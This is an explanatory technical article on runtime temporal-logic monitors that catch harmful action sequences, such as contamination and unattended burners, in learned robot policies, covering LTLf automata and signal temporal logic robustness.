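# Runtime temporal logic monitors for catching harmful action sequences in learned robot policies

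## Learned robot policies and harm that builds up over several steps

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a machine while it works and reports when the machine breaks a written rule. The field, runtime verification, took its name from a 2001 workshop, and some of the early work came from researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center who wanted safer software for spacecraft and rovers. Many monitors take their rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and time, such as "wash before touching the bowl" or "turn the burner off within ten minutes". On a robot, such a monitor could in principle catch a harm that no single movement reveals. How well this works depends first on the program that controls the robot and on the form the harm takes.

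### What a learned policy is

A robot's *policy* is the program that maps its observations to its next action. For a long time, roboticists derived policies from planning algorithms and control theory, and an engineer could trace a movement back to the code or equation behind it. A learned policy is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training, most often on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks by remote control.

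The best-known kind of learned robot policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the chicken in the pan") and outputs robot motions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model for text and images that the company had trained to output robot actions directly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

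Kadam and Parsa write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ holds the current camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints and gripper. The output Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions, called an *action chunk*. Chunks keep small errors from compounding and help compensate for the slowness of large networks. The largest RT-2 model ran at one to three cycles a second. Nvidia's GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to compute 16 actions and runs them at 120 a second, so one chunk covers roughly 0.13 seconds of movement. A robot that waits for each new chunk pauses between chunks, so many systems compute the next chunk while the current one runs. One such method, real-time chunking, fixes the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready and has the network fill in the rest, so new camera images can't change the next few movements.

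Most VLAs compute each chunk from the present moment only. Kadam and Parsa say this is because long histories take a lot of computation to process, and because a network trained on them can learn to rely on cues unrelated to the right action. But MemER stores selected past camera frames and can handle tasks that need several minutes of recall, and many navigation models keep some of their video history. For the other models, a gripper that touched raw chicken a minute ago produces the same input as a clean one, unless the chicken left a visible mark.

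Some recent robots don't use a VLA. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) connected a general vision-language model, GPT Astra, to a library of ready-made motor skills on a humanoid robot and gave it a lasting memory of places and objects. The robot tidied a kitchen it had never been in. Remembering where objects are doesn't provide rules about which actions may follow others, so the robot's action sequences still need to be checked. A monitor that reads only what happened can be added to either design.

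### Why the network offers no list of rules

Training does not give a policy a readable rule about raw meat that an operator could look up. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that rewards and demonstrations, the usual ways of telling a robot what to do, cannot precisely define complex or long-running requirements. Suppose every person in the training recordings washed the gripper after handling chicken. The network may have learned "wash after raw meat", or it may equally have learned "go to the tap when the sink is in view". The two rules lead to different behaviour only in a kitchen where the sink is out of sight.

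The network's internals are also hard to interpret. Each layer outputs a long list of numbers, and no single number stands for a fact such as "the gripper holds the bowl". *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. With language models, researchers have tools that relate the internals to words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that a VLA outputs motion, so those tools do not carry over cleanly.

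Sparse autoencoders can find meaningful features in learned robot policies, but researchers dispute how general those features are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a layer's output into many separate features, only a few of them active at once. Ahmed and colleagues named a feature only if one recorded fact held almost every time it was active, then tested the name on fresh episodes. In OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, they forced single named features on while the robot moved. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction rose from a quarter or less to at least 92%. Swann and colleagues had earlier concluded that most features are memorised, meaning they are active only on a narrow set of scenes. They found that at most one in ten features was general, and fewer than one in two hundred in OpenVLA.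 Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the earlier method, which averaged each frame into a single vector and relied on a person to pick the names.

Even the more hopeful result doesn't give an operator a way to prevent the bowl problem. The named features describe the present or the next moment, such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper closing next", and none is a rule connecting what is happening now to what happened earlier. Ahmed and colleagues also built an alarm on these features, but it learns from successful and failed attempts, where failure means that the robot never finished the task. Serving dinner in a contaminated bowl would therefore count as a success. An operator who wants the rule enforced has to write it down and check it outside the policy.

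### Checking one action and checking a history

The outside check has to catch sequences such as a kitchen robot handling raw chicken, then picking up a clean bowl, then leaving a burner on. The chicken and bowl steps come from *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for simulated robots. One of its rules forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching clean things until it has sanitised.

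A *predicate* is a yes-or-no fact about one moment, such as "the gripper touches raw food". A *trace* records, in time order, which predicates held or what the sensors measured at each step of an episode.

| Time | What the robot does | Predicates that hold | Check on this action alone | Check on the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Lifts raw chicken into a pan | Gripper touches raw food | Passes | Gripper now needs a wash before it touches anything clean |
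| 0:40 | Turns on the burner | Burner on | Passes | Burner now needs turning off |
| 1:30 | Picks up a clean bowl | Gripper touches clean dish; burner on | Passes | Violation: no wash since 0:10 |
| 9:00 | Slides the pan off the heat | Burner on | Passes | Burner still needs turning off |
| 10:00 | Drives out of the kitchen | Burner on | Passes | Violation, if the rule sets a deadline that has passed |

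Nothing the robot does at 1:30 is wrong by itself. Robots routinely pick up clean bowls, and a filter strict enough to block this pickup would block all the others too. This is *sequence-only harm*, in which each step would be acceptable alone and the damage comes only from the order, timing or accumulation of the steps.

A monitor can check the history without storing the whole run. For the bowl, it needs only a single bit, which turns on when the gripper touches raw food and off when the robot washes. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another simulated benchmark, uses the general form of this method. It pairs the state of the world with the monitor's own small memory, so the verdict at each step depends only on current values. The burner is harder to handle because the harm comes from an action the robot never takes. A filter that approves or rejects each proposed movement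 has nothing to reject, except perhaps the drive out of the door, and it can reject that only if someone has tied the rule to the door.

Whether a harm is sequence-only also depends partly on the robot's sensors. If a camera could show bacteria on the gripper, the monitor could check the gripper just before it touches the bowl and ignore the order of earlier events. Household robots have no such camera, so the monitor has to rely on the record of past contacts.

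None of this requires an attacker or a malicious instruction. Peng and colleagues gave VLAs ordinary household tasks and found that, depending on the policy, 6 to 21% of the runs that completed the task still broke a safety rule. These figures combine violations of conditions that must hold at every moment with violations of conditions on order. Unsafe success is therefore common, but runs that broke only a condition on order could be much rarer.

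### Hazards of context and hazards of time

*RoboSafe* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025), a safety guardrail for robots that plan with a vision-language model, separates two kinds of hidden risk. A *contextual* risk arises when the current situation, rather than earlier steps, makes a harmless-looking action dangerous, such as switching on a microwave with a metal fork inside. A *temporal* risk arises from an unsafe sequence over time, such as when the robot leaves a hot stove on.

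The two cases differ in when the evidence appears. The fork is visible at the moment of the action, if the robot can see it, while the evidence about the stove is spread over the preceding minutes. But the same hazard can fall into either category, depending on what the robot can observe. For example, Wang and colleagues also include the microwave in their temporal rules, which require the robot to have taken the fork out before it turns the microwave on. A monitor can check for the fork directly if the door is open and a camera points inside, but if the door is shut, it has to rely on a record that a fork went in and none came out.

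The temporal rules come in three forms. A prerequisite requires one action to happen before another can start. An obligation requires a risky action to be followed by its corrective action within a set number of steps, and an adjacency rule requires the corrective action to follow immediately.

*SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for robots that plan with language models, cuts the same territory differently, into three types of constraint on a sequence of actions:

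- A factual constraint is a condition that must hold in every state. The example is a blade that spins while a hand is inside, which must never happen.
- A causal constraint, p ≺ q, requires action p to come before action q, as with releasing the pressure before opening a pressure cooker.
- A temporal constraint, a:[t₁, t₂], requires action a to fall within a time window, as with turning off the stove within two steps.

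*SafeMind* would treat a fork in a microwave as a factual matter, like its own example of a cat in a microwave. It divides the rules that Wang and colleagues call temporal into two groups: prerequisites, which it calls causal, and obligations, which it calls temporal. This split is useful because a monitor can check the order of actions without a clock but needs one to check a deadline.

The definitions are less thorough than the examples, though. *SafeMind* counts a causal constraint as satisfied when p comes before q in the sequence, which works if each action happens once. But if the robot washes, handles chicken, and then picks up the bowl, the constraint is satisfied even though the bowl is contaminated. Huang and colleagues avoid this by restarting the requirement at every contact with raw food.

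Another gap is that both works treat a step as a whole named action, such as "turn on stove", because their agents plan in such actions. A VLA outputs motor commands, and at 50 commands a second, two steps last 40 milliseconds. Someone has to convert the stream of motion into events before a rule about "two steps" is meaningful.

### Four ways for harmless steps to add up

The most familiar kind of harm comes from doing steps in the wrong order. The chicken and the bowl are one example, and another is a robot that heats an empty pot because it lights the stove before filling it. Another of Huang and colleagues' rules forbids putting anything more into an occupied microwave until the robot has cleared it. The monitor has to keep track of what has happened and whether anything has since undone it.

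In a missed follow-up, the robot starts something and never completes it, as when it leaves a burner on. Huang and colleagues give a mechanical example, in which a robot that bumps a cabinet door while closing it has to draw back and reopen it. The monitor has to record that the first event requires a follow-up, and it needs a deadline or the end of the run to determine that the follow-up was missed.

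A condition can also end too early. Suppose a rule requires the gripper to stay in sanitiser for twenty seconds and the robot lifts it out after five. Only the duration is wrong, since each second in the bath was fine and the robot has to lift the gripper out eventually. Huang and colleagues' rule that a grasp must stay stable until release also requires a condition to hold for a period, but a violation is usually visible at the moment the bottle slips.

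Harm can build up from steps that matter little on their own. Suppose a robot rearranging refrigerator shelves takes the raw chicken out for ten minutes at a time, a dozen times in an afternoon. No single spell on the counter matters much, but together they give bacteria two hours of warmth. A monitor needs a running total to catch this, and neither *RoboSafe* nor *SafeMind* has a type of rule that adds anything up. A factual constraint could check the total if it were declared part of the state, but another program would have to keep it. Huang and colleagues do count the time a robot spends in violation, as a score for comparing policies, but that count starts only after a rule has been broken. In the chicken example, the monitor needs the total to detect the violation in the first place.

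### From sensor to intervention

A monitor for any of these cases runs in a loop. In each cycle, a perception program turns camera images, joint positions and contact forces into predicates. The predicate "the gripper touches raw food" is true when the gripper is in contact with an object and that object is raw. Huang and colleagues read the contact directly from the simulator and look up whether the object is raw in a catalogue of properties for 262 kinds of object and fixture. A physical robot has to estimate contact, and the estimate can be wrong.

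The predicates add one step to the trace, and the *runtime monitor* reads that step and updates its verdict on each rule. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), which covers robots that run the Robot Operating System (ROS), treats a trace as a finite sequence of observations, so a verdict can only concern what has happened so far. For that reason, *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024), a monitoring tool for ROS robots, allows three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or not enough information yet. At 0:40 in the kitchen, the verdict on the bowl is "not enough information yet", because the robot may still wash. At 1:30 it is "violated", and the monitor raises an alarm.

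Designers must decide separately what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor in *ManiGuard* only observes, which suits a benchmark because the run continues and Peng and colleagues can score task and safety independently. A robot in someone's kitchen needs a system that can also intervene. A *shield* restricts or replaces the policy's actions so that a rule stays satisfiable, for instance by preventing the robot from grasping the bowl until its gripper is clean. Wang and colleagues' guardrail does something similar without access to the model inside the robot, using only the instruction, the current observation and the proposed action. It blocks an action that the context makes dangerous. When a sequence breaks a temporal rule, it inserts the missing action, such as turning off the stove, and then returns the robot to its original plan.

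## Checking the order of events with finite-trace temporal logic

A monitor can raise its alarm at the clean bowl only if the raw-meat rule is written in a form that a program can evaluate after every step. Linear temporal logic is a common choice. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal logic for proving that programs behave correctly, and concentrated on two ideas. An *invariance* is a property that holds throughout a run, such as never dividing by zero. An *eventuality* is a guarantee that whenever one situation arises, another will follow, such as a request and its answer. Pnueli listed robot-driving programs among the systems the approach covers, as long as they change in discrete steps. The paper set aside deadlines and rules about order, such as not serving user B before user A if A asked first. The raw-meat rule is about order, and today's version of the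 logic can express it with an operator called *until*.

The standard version of temporal logic is defined over infinite runs because it was meant for systems that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems, one of Pnueli's main examples. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) still defines it this way, which suits its example of a robot that patrols a set of rooms indefinitely. A kitchen task ends, so it needs the version in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013), which examines what the same formulas mean on a finite run and calls the result LTLf.

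### The operators and what the end of a run does to them

Take a trace with steps numbered 0 to n. Each formula is either true or false at each step i:

| Formula | Name | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| a | predicate | a holds at step i |
| ○φ | next | i < n, and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |
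| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true at some step from i to n |
| □φ | always | φ is true at every step from i to n |

The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) have their usual meanings within a step. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Next and until are the only basic temporal operators, since ◇φ is short for "true U φ" and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ.

○φ is always false at the last step, because there is no next step. φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true, even if φ holds at every step. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) gives a more lenient version of each. *Weak next*, ●φ, is always true at the last step. *Weak until*, φ W ψ, means "φ U ψ, or else □φ", so it is also true if φ holds to the end.

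Some formulas mean something different over finite runs than over infinite ones. Over an infinite run, □◇check means that the robot checks the stove infinitely often, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that over a finite run it means only that the robot is checking the stove at the last step. An engineer who copied a patrol rule written for infinite runs would get a monitor that ignores every check before the last step.

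### Formulas for four kinds of rule

The three forms of temporal rule in *RoboSafe* each have a short formula, and so does a ban that lasts until something clears it.

A rule that one action must come before another uses the weak until operator, W. For example, ¬light W fill forbids the robot from lighting the stove before it has filled the pot. The ordinary until operator would also require the robot to fill a pot in every run, even one where it only makes toast. The rule permanently stops applying once the robot has filled the pot, so this pattern can't express a rule that requires washing again after each contact with raw food.

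An obligation after a trigger has the form □(light → ◇off), meaning that whenever the robot lights the burner, it turns the burner off at that step or later. The only deadline is the end of the run. De Giacomo and colleagues show how to write a deadline in steps. For two steps, the formula is □(light → (off ∨ ○off ∨ ○○off)). This method becomes clumsy on a robot that records 20 steps a second, because a ten-minute deadline covers 12,000 steps.

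Rules about consecutive steps use the next operator, ○. The formula □(bump → ○retract) requires a robot that bumps a door to draw back at the following step. If the bump comes at the last step, the robot breaks the rule only because the recording stopped. Weak next, which also holds when there is no next step, avoids this. De Giacomo and colleagues found the same problem in Declare, a language for describing business processes. One standard rule was meant to keep two tasks from happening next to each other, but on a finite trace its published formula also forbade the first task from being the last thing done.

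The raw-meat rule combines a trigger with a ban:

□(raw → (¬clean W wash))

Here "raw" means the gripper touches raw food, "clean" means it touches a clean dish, and "wash" means it is sanitised. After any contact with raw food, the gripper must not touch a clean dish until it has been sanitised.

### The SafeManip templates

Huang and colleagues published ten formulas of these kinds with *SafeManip*, as templates that a user fills in with the objects and fixtures of a task. They drew on a US workplace-safety manual and on the Food and Drug Administration's Food Code. Five of the ten are:

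| Hazard | Template | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable grasp | □(ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased)) | Once the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until release |
| Contamination | □(Contaminated → (¬CleanContact U Sanitized)) | After contamination, no contact with clean things until sanitised |
| Occupied enclosure | □(ItemInEnclosure → ○(¬InsertItem U EnclosureCleared)) | With something inside, no further insertion until the robot clears the space |
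| Unstable release | □(ObjReleased → ◇Settled) | Every released object comes to rest |
| Half-open door | □(ReachIn → FixOpen) | The robot reaches in only when the door or drawer is fully open |

Every template except the last needs memory. Huang and colleagues point out that most of the templates would give wrong results on real traces if taken literally. Their monitor runs 20 formulas over 52 predicates, and these formulas are more elaborate than the templates.

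The grasp rule fails in two ways. If the run ends while the robot is still holding a bottle correctly, ObjReleased never becomes true, so the rule is violated under ordinary until. The working version uses weak until instead. A bottle that slips out of the gripper and lands can also look like a release, which satisfies the template. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second formula requiring each grasp to end deliberately, which they take to mean that the gripper was opening or something already supported the object.

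A monitor can't refute the release rule's "eventually settled" condition before the final step, so the working version adds a timeout predicate that turns true 100 steps (five seconds) after the release. The formula then requires the timeout to stay false until the object settles.

For the microwave, the literal template would count any run that ends with food still inside as a violation, because ○ is false at the last step. The working version instead checks that the microwave is already empty when an object enters it. This replaces a rule about order with a check at a single step, which is possible because the simulator always has access to the microwave's contents.

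The contamination rule is easier to check in the simulator than its formula suggests. RoboCasa, the kitchen simulator used for most of the tests, has no washing action, so Sanitized is always false and the ban never lifts. The formula also leaves out much of the history, because a separate program tracks how contamination spreads, for example from meat to a cutting board to a plate, and passes only the result to the monitor.

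### From formula to automaton

Before the run, a program translates the formula into a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), which gives the monitor its small memory of the past. The DFA has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and combination of predicate values. Some states are *accepting*, and a trace satisfies the formula exactly when the DFA is in an accepting state after the last step.

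One way to find the states is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the run must still satisfy, and De Giacomo and colleagues base their translation on this idea. To satisfy □φ, a run must satisfy φ now and □φ from the next step on, if there is one. To satisfy φ U ψ, it must satisfy ψ now, or φ now and φ U ψ from the next step.

Write R for the raw-meat rule. While the gripper touches no raw food, what remains after each step is R again. After it touches raw food, what remains is R plus the ban, ¬clean W wash. A wash meets the ban and leaves R. If the gripper touches a clean dish before the wash, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. A second contact with raw food adds another copy of the same ban, which changes nothing. So there are only three possible remainders, and each becomes a state:

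- *Clear*: R remains. This is the start state.
- *Exposed*: R and the ban remain.
- *Violated*: nothing can satisfy the rule any more, and no step leads out.

Clear and Exposed are accepting states. If the rule used the ordinary until, Exposed would not be accepting, and a robot that finished with an unwashed gripper would break the rule even if it had touched nothing clean.

Here is the automaton on a longer run in the kitchen:

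| Step | What the robot does | Predicates that hold | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lifts raw chicken into a pan | raw | Exposed |
| 2 | Turns on the burner | none | Exposed |
| 3 | Washes the gripper | wash | Clear |
| 4 | Moves a clean bowl | clean | Clear |
| 5 | Turns the chicken over | raw | Exposed |
| 6 | Moves a clean plate | clean | Violated |
| 7 | Washes the gripper | wash | Violated |
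| 8 | Picks up a clean spoon | clean | Violated |

The robot performs the same kind of action at steps 4 and 6, and only the state distinguishes them. A causal constraint like those in *SafeMind* would have allowed step 6 because of the wash at step 3.

After step 4 the automaton is back in its start state. This state doesn't record the first contact with the chicken, because that contact can no longer affect any verdict. Any two histories that lead to the same state are interchangeable under the rule, so the monitor does only one table lookup per step.

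Automata can also track some patterns that no LTLf formula can express, such as De Giacomo and Vardi's example of a sequence of even length. A stove with a single on/off button raises the same difficulty. An automaton needs only two states to track whether the number of presses is odd or even, but no LTLf formula can require an even number. De Giacomo and Vardi propose an extension, LDLf, that adds regular expressions and can express everything a finite automaton can. In a kitchen, it would usually be easier to give the monitor a predicate for "burner on".

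### How large the automaton can get

*Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata* (De Giacomo and Favorito, 2021) explains that, in the worst case, the size of the DFA is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The usual translation has two steps, and each can cause an exponential increase. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, and each of its states is a set of subformulas. The second makes the automaton deterministic by making each new state a set of the old ones. The actual automaton for the raw-meat rule has three states, far fewer than the worst case allows. The rule has seven subformulas, counting itself, so a rough bound is 2⁷ = 128 states after the first step and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, after the second.

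The gap comes from how obligations merge. In the raw-meat rule, ten contacts with raw food leave the same ban as one. But if a rule requires a sensor reading exactly ten steps after every dose of detergent, each dose needs its own reading. The automaton then has to record which of the last ten steps included a dose, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states besides the violated one. If the rule instead required a reading *within* ten steps, one reading would satisfy the requirement for every outstanding dose. The automaton would only have to track the oldest outstanding dose, so 12 states would be enough.

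The *SafeManip* templates have small automata because most have one trigger and one condition that ends the obligation, and repeated triggers merge. Long waits don't add states, because a counter outside the automaton supplies the timeout predicate. Huang and colleagues compile each rule separately, so twenty rules with three states each need 60 states, whereas a single automaton for all of them could need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But separate automata can't detect when two rules have become impossible to satisfy together.

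Longer formulas are less of a problem in practice than the worst case suggests. De Giacomo and Favorito note that the DFA is manageable in most cases. Their method builds automata for the innermost parts of a formula first and minimizes them as it combines them. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) constructs states only as they are needed, instead of building the complete automaton in advance. It uses this approach to compute strategies, but the approach suits a monitor even better, since a monitor visits only one state per step.

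Rewriting the rule to refer only to the past can also limit the size of the automaton. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) covers a logic whose operators refer only to the past, for which the automaton is at most singly exponential in the size of the formula. Written this way, the raw-meat rule becomes "whenever the gripper touches a clean dish, it has not touched raw food since its last wash".

### Counting violations after the first

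At step 8 of the kitchen run, the automaton is still in Violated, although the robot has washed and can safely pick up the spoon. This is logically correct, because the rule has to hold at every step and a run that has broken it once can't repair it. But a plain automaton therefore reports only the first violation, so its output doesn't show how many violations occurred or how long they lasted.

The grasp-stability rule shows the problem more clearly, because a grasp can fail and recover several times while the robot carries one object. A grasp is stable if the object shifts by less than 3 centimetres and turns by less than about 17 degrees, relative to the gripper, from one step to the next. With weak until, the rule's automaton also has three states. It starts in *Idle*, moves to *Holding* when the robot has a stable grasp, and returns to *Idle* when the robot releases the object. If the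 grasp becomes unstable before the release, the automaton moves to *Violated* and stays there.

Huang and colleagues solve the problem by pairing every rule with a *recovery formula*, which describes what ends a violation. For the grasp, in simplified notation, it is:

□((grasped ∧ ¬stable) → ◇(stable ∨ ¬grasped))

When the rule's automaton reaches Violated, the monitor records the violation and starts tracking the recovery formula with a second automaton. Once the object moves with the gripper again, or the gripper no longer holds it, the monitor returns the first automaton to its start state. This *re-arms* the rule so the monitor can catch the next violation.

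Suppose a robot grasps a bottle at step 100 and puts it down at step 260. The bottle slips during steps 140 to 143 and again during steps 200 and 201. A plain automaton reports one violation at step 140 and stays in Violated until the end of the run. With re-arming, the monitor reports two violations, lasting 0.2 and 0.1 seconds.

The monitor can also count how often each rule comes into force. Without that count, results for a rule of the form □(a → …) can be falsely reassuring, because any run in which a never happens satisfies the rule. In LIBERO, the other simulator that Huang and colleagues used, 6 of the 20 rules never come into force. The contamination rule is one of them, because LIBERO has no raw food.

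The recovery condition affects what the monitor catches later. If a wash re-arms the raw-meat rule, the automaton is in Clear after step 7 and the spoon correctly passes. If releasing the plate re-armed the rule instead, the automaton would return to Clear while the gripper was still dirty, and the next clean dish would pass too. One remedy is a trigger that stays true as long as the danger lasts. In *SafeManip*, the contamination predicate stays true once the robot has touched raw food, so the ban resumes as soon as the monitor re-arms the rule.

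## Checking quantities and deadlines with signal temporal logic

LTLf works with yes-or-no facts and numbered steps. Before an LTLf monitor can check that a robot is keeping a full cup level, another program must convert the tilt angle into a predicate, which doesn't show whether the cup came within one degree of the limit or ten. Deadlines are also awkward because they must be counted in steps, and the ten-minute limit covers 12,000 of them. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles measured quantities and time intervals directly. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), where a signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as an angle or a voltage. They started from a bounded subset of MITL, an existing logic for real-time rules, and added conditions on measured values.

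STL formulas look like LTLf formulas with two changes. A predicate compares a measurement with a threshold, as in tilt < 15, and a temporal operator can carry an interval. □[0,10] φ requires φ at every moment of the next ten seconds, and ◇[0,10] φ requires it at least once in that time. Nesting the two operators allows a single rule to set both a deadline and a duration. In a later journal paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal that must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300.

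### How robustness measures a margin

STL monitors usually return a number, called *robustness*, as well as a verdict. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) introduced the idea in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, using a closely related logic. They compare two signals under a rule that requires a signal to rise above 10 within two time units whenever it drops below −10. Both satisfy the rule, but one does so only barely, and a little noise is enough to make it fail.

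Fainekos and Pappas define robustness as the largest disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes, with a minus sign if the signal violates the rule. This is hard to compute exactly, because it is the distance to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. They therefore also give a recursive estimate that uses only minimums and maximums. The estimate never overstates the distance, so it is safe to rely on. STL tools use the same recursion, in which ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at time t:

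| Formula | True at time t if | ρ at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) > c | the measured value f(x) exceeds c | f(x(t)) − c |
| ¬φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both are true | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times |
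| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t until t′ | maximum over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t until t′ |

The signal satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. Papers differ in how they treat a result of zero.

### A tilted cup and a burner left on

Suppose a robot has to keep a cup's tilt under 15 degrees while carrying it. The rule is □(carrying → tilt < 15), which is equivalent to □(¬carrying ∨ tilt < 15). "Carrying" is either true or false, so it has no natural margin. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes a monitoring tool for robots, offers the convention of assigning such a condition plus infinity when it is true and minus infinity when it is false. The "or" then equals 15 − tilt while the robot carries the cup. At all other times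 it equals plus infinity, which does not affect the minimum that □ takes over time.

On one trip the tilt reads 3, 6, 11, 13, 9, 4 and 2 degrees. The margins below the 15-degree limit are 12, 9, 4, 2, 6, 11 and 13 degrees, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 2 degrees. If the tilt had peaked at 18 degrees instead of 13, the robustness would be −3. If the robot never picked up a cup, the robustness would be plus infinity, which indicates that the run never tested the rule.

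The margin can also help rule out violations between readings. Fainekos and Pappas showed that, under certain conditions on the sampling, a rule that holds on the samples also holds for the continuous signal if the signal can't change by more than the margin between samples. Suppose the robot reads the tilt 20 times a second and its wrist can turn at 100 degrees a second. Every moment is within 25 milliseconds of a reading, so the tilt can rise at most 2.5 degrees above the nearest reading. The 2-degree margin on this trip is too small to rule out a hidden violation, though a 4-degree margin would be enough.

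The second example is a burner that must be off within 120 seconds of coming on:

□(start → ◇[0,120] power < 50)

Here "start" is true at the moment the burner comes on, and a burner that draws less than 50 watts counts as off. Suppose the burner draws 1,500 watts when on and nothing when off. The largest margin in the window is then 50 − 0 = 50 watts if the robot switches the burner off in time, and 50 − 1,500 = −1,450 watts if it doesn't.

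Because these margins are in watts, they don't show how close the robot came to the deadline. A timer that counts the seconds since the burner came on, and returns to zero when it goes off, allows a simpler rule, □(timer ≤ 120), with its margin in seconds:

| Burner goes off after | Robustness using power | Robustness using a timer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 50 W | 30 s |
| 119 seconds | 50 W | 1 s |
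| 121 seconds | −1,450 W | −1 s |
| 8 hours | −1,450 W | −28,680 s |

Yamaguchi and colleagues also mention a more general remedy, Donzé and Maler's *time robustness*, which measures how far a signal would have to shift in time to change the verdict.

### Looking ahead and looking back

The first burner rule refers to the future, so a monitor may have to wait until t + 120 to judge a switch-on at time t. Past-time STL uses operators that refer to the past instead. H[a,b] φ ("historically") requires φ to be true at every moment from b seconds ago to a seconds ago, and O[a,b] φ ("once") requires it to be true at at least one of those moments. The formula φ S ψ ("since") requires that ψ was true at some point and that φ has been true ever since. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses only past-time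 rules, because a monitor can evaluate them at any moment without predicting anything.

The *look-back horizon* of a past-time formula is how far back a monitor must look to evaluate it. A predicate has a horizon of zero, and "and" and "or" take the larger horizon of their two parts. H[a,b] φ and O[a,b] φ each have a horizon of b plus the horizon of φ. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculate the same quantity for future-time rules. One of their rules for a Toyota service robot requires the path-following error to fall below a limit within five seconds after every moment in a seven-second interval, so the rule spans 12 seconds.

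A tool can turn a future-time rule with bounded intervals into a past-time rule by postponing the check until all the readings are in. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this *pastification*. At each step, the monitor for the burner rule then evaluates:

O[120,120] start → O[0,120] power < 50

In words, if the burner came on exactly 120 seconds ago, it must have been off at some moment since. The monitor can evaluate this immediately, but it doesn't find the violation any earlier, because in either form the violation becomes certain only 120 seconds after the burner comes on.

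Pastification can delay an alarm. Suppose a single formula requires that whenever a burner turns on, it has a pan on it and turns off within 120 seconds. The conversion postpones every part of the formula by the longest horizon in it, so the monitor would report a missing pan two minutes late. An engineer can avoid this by writing separate rules for the pan and the time limit.

The raw-meat rule has no finite horizon, because the last contact with raw food could have happened at any time. Its past-time form uses "since" without a time limit, but the monitor still needs only one bit of memory. Hoxha and colleagues' version of the logic has finite windows and no "since", so it can't express the rule unless someone adds a time limit or supplies contamination as a separate signal.

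### Bounds on an unfinished run

A monitor can often reach a verdict before an interval is over. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) calculate the lowest and highest robustness that any continuation of the run could produce. Until a reading arrives, its bounds are the margins at the worst and best values the signal could take, and once it arrives, both bounds equal its actual margin. The monitor then applies the minimums and maximums separately to the lower bounds and the upper bounds.

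Take a six-second trip under the rule □[0,6](tilt < 15), with a tilt that can lie anywhere from 0 to 180 degrees:

| Time | Tilt | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3° | 12 | −165 | 12 | Not enough information yet |
| 1 s | 6° | 9 | −165 | 9 | Not enough information yet |
| 2 s | 12° | 3 | −165 | 3 | Not enough information yet |
| 3 s | 18° | −3 | −165 | −3 | Violated |
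| 4 s | 9° | 6 | −165 | −3 | Violated |
| 5 s | 4° | 11 | −165 | −3 | Violated |
| 6 s | 2° | 13 | −3 | −3 | Violated |

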